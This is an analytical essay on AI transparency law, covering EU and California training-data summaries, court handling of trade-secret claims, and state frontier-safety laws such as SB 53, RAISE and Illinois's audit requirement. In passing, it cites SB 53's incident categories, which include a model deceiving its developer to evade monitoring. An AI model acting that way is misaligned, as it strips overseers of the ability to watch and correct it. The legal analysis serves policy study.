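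Reputation alone seems to deter very poor performance more than it encourages excellence. Five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. A legal penalty could push them to disclose more if officials were likely to impose it. But Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure can divert officials from policing more harmful conduct, and Meehan warns that large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller competitors.

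The size of the penalty matters as well as its likelihood. New York's fines are much smaller than the cost of a discrimination case, so even a diligent DCWP might not persuade an employer to publish a damaging audit. The city could raise the fines, or legislators could create a safe harbour, which would shield employers from liability for what they publish in their audits. A safe harbour would probably produce more honest audits, but people rejected by a biased tool would find it harder to use those audits in court.

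## Whether training-data summaries tell outsiders enough

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, not the data itself. How useful a summary is depends on what an outsider wants to know. A company choosing a model for Polish customers may only need to know whether the training data included Polish text. An artist who suspects that a developer copied her drawings needs to know whether those specific drawings were included, and a summary is a poor way to find out.

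### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's name for foundation models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This applies to free and open-source models too. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

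The Commission published the template in July 2025. It could have let developers leave out whatever they considered confidential. Instead, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains, it decided in advance how much they must reveal about each kind of source:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
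| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
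| Users of its products | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Output of AI models | Names of the general-purpose models if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |

The template asks for the most detail about public sources, where the economic case for secrecy is weakest. Developers report only a total for each kind of content, in one of three ranges, and don't have to say how much each source contributed. Text is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer in that range may have used 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for such ranges after Open Future had proposed precise figures.

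In the last part of the form, developers must describe how they removed illegal content and respected copyright holders' opt-outs. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but copyright holders can opt out of it.

### California's list

California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, provides no standard form for disclosures. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law requires disclosures in 12 categories and also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model.

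According to Shen and colleagues, the main items a developer must disclose include where its data came from, what purpose each source serves, roughly how many data points it has, and how it cleaned or filtered them. They also include whether the datasets contain personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

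The bill originally required "a description" of the data. After opponents objected that it was vague and protected trade secrets poorly, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points in general ranges.

The two laws differ most in what happens to a developer that publishes too little:

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Common template | None |
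| Enforcer | AI Office | None named, but probably the attorney general, under the state's Unfair Competition Law |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |
| Private lawsuits | The Act creates no right to sue | Possible for people who lost money because of the missing disclosure |
| Start | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |

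The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The penalty under the California law would depend on how a court counted violations. But the attorney general would first have to commit scarce staff time to a case in a field where, as Shen and colleagues note, the state has little expertise.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for this. A copyright holder cannot use AB 2013 to sue a developer merely for training on her work. She would have to show that the developer's failure to disclose had harmed her, and she could win restitution or a court order but no civil penalty. A frank disclosure could help her bring a much larger copyright claim. Developers therefore face the same choice as New York employers with bad audits, and may find it cheaper to disclose too little.

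### An illustrator's question

Shen and colleagues sort the possible disclosures about training data into five levels:

- Level 1a describes the datasets, including their sources, their size and whether they contain personal or copyrighted material.
- Level 1b describes how the developer obtained them, including licences, consent, and who labelled the data and for what pay.
- Level 2a lets an outsider submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. This is a membership query.
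- Level 2b gives access to part of the data.
- Level 2c gives access to all of it.

They then work out the least a developer must disclose to meet each of the aims people have for these laws. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only level 1a. An auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used her work, or her name and face, needs a membership query. Neither the EU nor California requires anything beyond level 1. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements the specification gap.

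Suppose an illustrator has published drawings on her own website, on a large art-sharing platform, and through a picture library that licenses them for her. She wants to know whether a developer trained an image model on them.

Under the European law, an artist whose website holds 200 drawings will probably not find it on a developer's list of scraped domains. A developer that scraped a million domains has to name only the 100,000 that supplied the most content, and a small company could stop at 1,000. The Commission recommends that developers answer when a copyright holder asks about an unlisted domain, but they can refuse.

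The art-sharing platform is more likely to appear. But the list gives only domain names, so the illustrator would learn that the developer took something from the platform, not whether it took her drawings. The picture library need not appear at all, because a developer with licences for images has to say only that it has them. The Commission reasons that copyright holders are parties to these licences and so already know about them. The illustrator may not know, because the library may have signed on her behalf, and she would have to ask it.

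Her best chance is that the developer used a large public dataset. The developer must then name and link to the dataset, and she can search it for her drawings. If the developer used only part of the dataset, it must explain in general terms how it chose that part, so she may find a drawing there and still not know whether the developer used it.

Popular AI uses the example of an illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on her drawings. It says a California summary may give her only a dataset source and the period in which the developer collected the data. If she published a drawing after that period ended, she can probably rule it out. For older drawings, the summary may help her investigate, but it won't tell her whether they were used.

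With a membership query, she would upload a drawing and get a yes or no. She wouldn't see anyone else's work, and the developer wouldn't have to publish a list of sources. But somebody has to decide what counts as a match. A search for identical files would miss a cropped or resized copy that a fan had posted on a blog, just as a search for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues also warn that providing queries is costly and might reveal proprietary information about how a developer trains its models.

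She would also have to trust the answer. Only someone with access to the training data can confirm that a "no" is correct, and testing the finished model is a poor substitute. A model may have memorised a work without reproducing it on request. Shen and colleagues also cite research by Ken Liu and others showing that a language model can complete a passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data. Artists could hide marks in future drawings that would show up in a model's output, but nobody has yet made marks that reliably survive a developer's attempts to remove them, and this method can't help with drawings already online.

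This is part of what Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap, in which a law may require a statement that nobody is equipped to check. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an American court let copyright owners inspect training data for their works. That is far more access than either summary law offers, but the owners got it only after suing.

Even reliable confirmation that her drawing was used in training may not help the illustrator. If American courts treat training on copyrighted work as fair use, which needs no permission, she will have no claim. Her position would be better in Europe if she had opted out before the developer collected the drawing. Membership queries would not close what Shen and colleagues call the impact gap, the distance between published information and changed conduct.

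### What developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements under AB 2013. OpenAI's short statement lists publicly available data, data from third parties, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company says it takes steps to reduce personal information. Google wrote one brief statement for its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference" protected material and that some include consumer or personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item on the law's list.

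Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. This seems right for the illustrator, who could read all three without learning anything about her drawings. But someone who wants to know whether OpenAI trains on users' conversations can find a useful answer and learn that they can opt out. The differences between the statements suggest that AB 2013 leaves the level of detail largely to each company. If California accepts Google's shorter statement, Anthropic has little legal reason to keep writing a longer one.

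The European template makes summaries easier to compare, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade them. It divides the template into 242 checks. One is whether the developer gives its name, and another is whether it gives its contact details. An evaluator gives each check one point, half a point or nothing, and the important checks count for more. The checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a grade for transparency. Those on accessibility and comprehension produce a grade for usefulness, meaning how far people could act on the information.

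In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, reviewers could find only five to grade. Four came from fairly small developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth was a Microsoft file that followed much of the template but was not labelled as the required summary. Asked about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The file scored 33 per cent for transparency, compared with 93 per cent for the Swiss summary.

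In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues could find no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They suggested that the companies were exploiting the year before the Commission could enforce the rule. They also pointed out that small teams had produced good summaries, so large companies could hardly claim that the task was too difficult. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* also complained that summaries were missing for major new models, and quoted the general description of data sources in Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro.

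Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 public summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the website where the Lab publishes its grades, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the Lab thought needed one. Google had published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro by then.

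Between August and December, the number of summaries the Lab found doubled from 39 to 80, but the number missing more than doubled, from 20 to 46, as developers kept releasing models. The share of models on its lists with a summary fell slightly, from 39 of 59 to 80 of 126. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80, including some for old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because one summary can cover several models with the same training content and the Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

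Small, open developers still get most of the best grades:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
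| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

No large developer has an A on either measure. Most score lower on usefulness than on transparency, which suggests that they fill in the form but give answers that people would struggle to act on.

The grades assess the documents, however, not whether what developers wrote in them is true. "Correctness" is one of the criteria, but an evaluator who cannot see the training data cannot detect a plausible falsehood. The method also drops questions that do not apply. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data, so Bria had fewer chances to lose points than a company that scrapes the web. A developer can also lose points for leaving optional fields blank, even though this is legal.

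Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves. One of them scored each summary and another checked the result, so their lack of disagreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scores would have been. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with the people it is meant to help, such as copyright holders. A difference between a C and a C+ therefore means little, but the choice of weights can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between the Swiss summary and Midjourney's.

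IBM and Writer were among the three highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the Lab could find no European summary for four IBM models or two of Writer's. Either the companies put their summaries where the Lab did not look, or a company can be unusually open in answering researchers' questions and still neglect a legal form. Blankvoort and colleagues say that finding the summaries was their biggest difficulty, as it was with New York's scattered audits. They recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

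### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them three weeks later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes formal letters, dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information", that were not easy to answer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

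More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries. The companies must reply by law. If a company does not reply, it can expect a second request, and then a fine if it still does not answer. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a step before any formal investigation. In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the office as investigating.

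The AI Office has started with the easiest failure to prove, a missing summary. It can establish this by looking for the summary and then asking the company. Deciding whether a vague summary is "sufficiently detailed" is harder and will matter more to anyone who reads the summaries. Developers would learn far more about what the law requires from a fine for a C-grade summary than from a fine for having none.

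The AI Office has also launched a complaints tool, which the illustrator could use to report that a developer's list of domains looks incomplete. But the AI Office will not look for her drawings, because the Commission's notice rules out both work-by-work assessments and checks on whether a developer used specific content.

### Whether a summary should list works

The Commission can reasonably reply that the law does not require what the illustrator is asking for. The notice says that a list of every work would go beyond a "summary". It also mentions other users of the summary, such as companies that build products on a model and want to know how diverse its data is, and researchers studying its limitations. Copyright holders can still use ordinary legal remedies, including court orders for information.

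Summaries also have a practical defence. California legislators have considered another bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this practically impossible in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ai training* page. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, software companies can register code without showing it to the public, and a website may mix registered images with freely licensed ones. He expects that only the largest companies could afford to try to comply.

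This objection to a list is persuasive, but it barely applies to membership queries. The developer would not need to know who owns anything, because the illustrator would bring her own drawing and ask whether it was in the training data. The Commission's voluntary scheme for answering questions about unlisted domains already works this way, though only for whole websites. Making the scheme compulsory would help people with small websites much more than adding a few thousand more names to the public list.

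The Commission began a review in May that will examine, among other things, whether copyright holders have adequate access to information about training data, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The Commission may propose further legislation in early 2027.

### The choices behind the data

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a much more detailed account of a dataset's contents would leave out what matters, which is why the developer included them and how anyone could contest that decision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, run their own crawlers, and outsiders do not know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers shows that such settings can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A list of domains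 would show the result, but not which setting produced it or whether anyone had considered an alternative.

Orr adds that developers build datasets by trial and error and write the documentation afterwards, as though each step had followed from the last. Readers cannot tell where the developer might have decided differently. If he is right, more detail of this kind could make a dataset look better justified than it is.

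His objection matters more for some questions than for others. The illustrator mainly wants to know whether her drawings are in the data, and cares less about the developer's motives. Someone who thinks a model treats a dialect badly needs to know the developer's reasons, because a developer that never looked for text in that dialect has to justify something different from one that collected it and then filtered it out as low quality.

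The European template does a little of this by including questions about the purpose and behaviour of crawlers. But developers do not have to report how they selected data to make a model more capable, and the Commission's notice treats exactly how they curate data as commercially sensitive. The decisions that Orr most wants to see are therefore among those the template was designed to protect.

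## Who decides what may be withheld

The European Commission decided in advance, for every developer, which facts about training data were too sensitive to publish. But most secrecy claims come up one at a time. A company says that a formula, a test result or an account of an accident must stay private, and the dispute is about whether anyone else can check that claim. A court or regulator may look at the material and rule on it, a law may leave the choice to the company within limits, or an employee may take the secret to the authorities without the company's consent.

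### A court or regulator looks at the material

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

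According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company gave her, among other information, a score showing very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The company said only that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a proper explanation, or at least adequate reasons for not giving one. The company told her nothing more, and the Vienna authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done enough. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the data about her, the formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had produced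 by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check the answer. That list would contain other people's personal data, so the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise or easy to follow. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In this case, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the actual assessment came to differ so much from the score it had sent her.

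If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had a general rule against access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected that rule because EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

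This is a way out of Katyal's paradox, since somebody independent can inspect the alleged secret without making it public. It also partly answers the worry about selective explanations. A lender that told the woman from the eastern districts about her income but not her postcode would risk being caught if the authority had the formula. But a company must hand over the material only when it claims that something is protected. A company that gives a misleading explanation and claims no secret can avoid this check, unless the authority uses its separate power to demand information.

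The Court also did not list what CK must receive if the balance goes against her. It held only that the outcome should not be a refusal to tell her anything. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as she did. The Court's judgment came more than five years after she had won a final ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

American courts have handled similar complaints very differently. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his high-risk scores from COMPAS, whose maker would not reveal how the program weighs its inputs. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it was calculated. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check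 the facts that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Wisconsin judges may still consider COMPAS scores, but reports containing them must carry warnings, including one that the maker has kept the weights secret. The court never examined the program, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

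In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to source code that its owner, Cybergenetics, regarded as a trade secret. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder, relying partly on the company's TrueAllele program, which calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Pickett's lawyers wanted their experts to study the code before a judge decided whether a jury could hear the result. The court granted access under a protective order, which would let the defence test the program's reliability while keeping the code from competitors. It did not rule on whether TrueAllele was reliable.

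The Houston school district evaluated teachers with a program that estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and it used the results in decisions about dismissal. The software company SAS kept the method secret. Teachers could not verify their scores, and the district acknowledged that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' other claims but let their due process claim go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. In his view, if a public body makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, it should drop the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled that year and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

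In both Wisconsin and Houston, the software suppliers kept their methods secret. Loomis served a sentence that he could not fully challenge, whereas the Houston district lost the use of its software. The Houston solution is attractive because nobody has to decide whether the trade secret is genuine. A supplier can keep its method secret, but a public body cannot then use that method to dismiss people. The drawback is that due process binds only public bodies, so a private lender or AI developer would not face the same choice.

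### The developer decides, within limits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the developer decide first what to withhold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act requires two main kinds of publication (text reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53*, 2025).

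A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must explain in the framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow the framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

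The second publication is a report on each new model. Every covered developer has to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

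Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that can break into at least five of ten test networks. Its new model breaks into seven. The company releases the model without the safeguards and blacks out the number, noting that it has removed a test result for cybersecurity reasons. The note describes and justifies the redaction, and readers might well find it reasonable, but they cannot tell that the company has broken its promise.

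Breaking the promise is unlawful, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An unnecessary redaction could also make the document non-compliant. But SB 53 doesn't require any official to compare a published document with the original, so the evidence kept under the five-year rule is useful only to an attorney general who already has a reason to ask for it.

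The company might not need to redact the number. SB 53 requires only a summary of test results, so the company could leave the number out of the summary and have no redaction to justify. A summary that was materially misleading about the risk would break a separate ban on false statements, though that ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to justify redactions may therefore encourage companies to write vaguely instead, which is harder for readers to notice.

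The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller ones must also publish some information.

Some material goes to the state but not to the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Large developers also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All these reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, which normally lets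 people request government documents. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual account of incidents in anonymised, aggregated form.

California's legislators justified the exemption by arguing that releasing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is plausible for a report describing a weakness that hasn't been fixed. But the exemption covers all of them, so a journalist cannot obtain even an old report about a problem the developer has fixed. The Court of Justice would not let Austria make such a blanket rule, but that case concerned a person's access to information about herself, and nobody has a comparable personal claim to an AI company's incident reports.

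### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that it be changed later. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the two laws share a core of published risk frameworks and incident reports to state officials. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

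The permitted grounds for redaction in New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* summarises them, are trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois reproduced California's redaction clause almost word for word. The larger differences are elsewhere:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
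| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the AI law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with published frameworks from January 2028 |

The audit matters most for what developers keep secret. An Illinois auditor must be able to see the unredacted version of everything a large developer publishes under the law. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor should presumably check whether each redaction was necessary. In the test-network example, the auditor would see the figure of seven, compare it with the promised limit of five, and have to describe the deviation.

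The auditor's report then goes to the developer, which may redact it before publishing it and sending a copy to the state. If the Illinois emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report, the developer may redact that copy too. A company would struggle to argue that hiding a finding of non-compliance was necessary to protect a trade secret, but the auditor might be the only outsider who knew about the finding. Although the law forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

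Illinois, like California, exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. It also exempts the auditor's working papers and any unredacted audit report that officials obtain. A resident who suspects that a developer has redacted too much would have to persuade an official to investigate.

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the first version of New York's bill required outside evaluation and met fierce opposition. One version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly audit from 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the auditor would also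 have sent the attorney general a summary of the findings. The enacted law only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

### Trust, verification and enforcement

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, however, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

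The text of SB 53 supports the critics on redactions. Officials can receive information and bring a case, but the law does not require them to examine what developers have removed. *Trust but Verify* itself says that California must strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The paper's writing group knows the law well, partly because some members helped to shape it. Singer also worked on the advice that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. One member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

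The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that told developers exactly which tests to run might be out of date within months. That is a reason to let companies write their own safety rules, but it doesn't justify letting them decide which evidence of compliance outsiders may see, because a state could leave the rules flexible and still have somebody check the redactions.

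California seems not to have announced any penalties under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and *Trust but Verify* was still discussing choices at the beginning of implementation in November 2026. New York and Illinois had nothing to enforce yet. The lack of penalties does not show whether developers complied, because a wrongful redaction is hard to detect from outside. The attorney general could learn more by choosing redactions at random and asking developers for the original text, which they must keep.

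California may soon require more checking of AI companies. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent verification and on placing auditors inside companies. Another new California law provides for government-approved auditors, but companies don't have to use them. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the proposed Assure Act, which would put outside auditors in the largest developers and extend the state's rules to more companies.

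Congress could also replace the state laws. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes a draft bill that a bipartisan pair of House members released in June. It would build on the three states' approach, override other state law, and have a federal centre license independent organisations to audit the development of large models. Whether it improved on the Illinois law would depend partly on whether the auditors could give the government unredacted findings.

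For now, California's rules leave a secrecy claim untested by default, and New York's, which follow them closely, probably do too. *Loomis* also left the claim untested, but Wisconsin judges at least receive a warning that they are relying on something nobody has explained to them. A redacted safety report includes the developer's own explanation, which a reader may mistake for proof that somebody has checked the claim. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Judge Bernal examined xAI's claim more closely by asking the company to say what its secret was, although he never saw the datasets.

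### An employee reveals the secret

An employee who has seen the original document can test a redaction without waiting for an audit. American federal law protects this in limited circumstances. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the statute that gave Katyal some hope, provides immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law in two situations:

- The person reveals the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
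- The person includes it in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or similar proceeding, so that the public cannot read it.

An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, provided that any court filing containing it is sealed. The Act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the Act.

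The immunity does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper, as Christopher Wylie did with Cambridge Analytica's, and it does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the information. A worker may also have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he had acted solely to report a violation.

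The requirement that the employee suspect a violation of law is a more serious limit for AI, because a developer can do something dangerous without breaking the law. Current and former employees of AI companies made this point in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, when considering the bill that Newsom later vetoed, quoted the letter to support stronger duties on companies to share what they know about risks.

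SB 53 narrows the gap by making a large developer's framework binding. In the test-network example, releasing the model without the promised safeguards is now a violation, even though no statute mentions test networks. An employee who knows about the seven can confidentially give the unredacted report to the attorney general, who would then have both versions. The federal immunity should cover any trade secrets in the report.

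California also protects some employees from punishment for reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter.

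The protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill protected any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. A software engineer who notices the missing number while working on something else would probably not qualify. A contractor hired to run the tests apparently would not qualify either, since the definition mentions only employees.

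California's general whistleblower law already protects employees of any kind who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it, so "illusion" is too strong for reports about broken rules. The engineer could use that law to report that the company had ignored its own framework. Her position would be weaker if the release were dangerous but legal because the framework contained no relevant promise. The narrow definition matters most in that case, which also worried the signers of the 2024 letter. The definition may also discourage employees who are protected, because they have to work out which statute covers them when deciding whether to risk their careers.

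The other two states protect whistleblowers differently. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee but, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has violated the AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labour law partly makes up for this by covering reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

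The public may learn nothing new even from a successful report. California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the attorney general will publish only an anonymised annual account of them. If the attorney general reads the unredacted document and decides the company was entitled to black out the number, no one else has to be told that an employee objected.

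## Whether outside reviewers can stand in for the public

An attorney general who reads an unredacted safety report may never tell anyone what was in it. A developer can instead show confidential material to an outside reviewer who publishes a judgement on it. Readers still don't see the evidence, but they learn what an independent reviewer concluded from it. The value of that judgement depends on what the reviewer saw, who could change the text before publication, and how much the conclusion relies on material nobody else can see.

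The work usually goes in four steps:

1. The developer gives the reviewer the full version of a safety report, sometimes with internal data and interviews.
2. The reviewer asks questions, judges whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions, and drafts a review.
3. The developer reads the draft and asks for redactions.
4. The public reads what remains of both documents.

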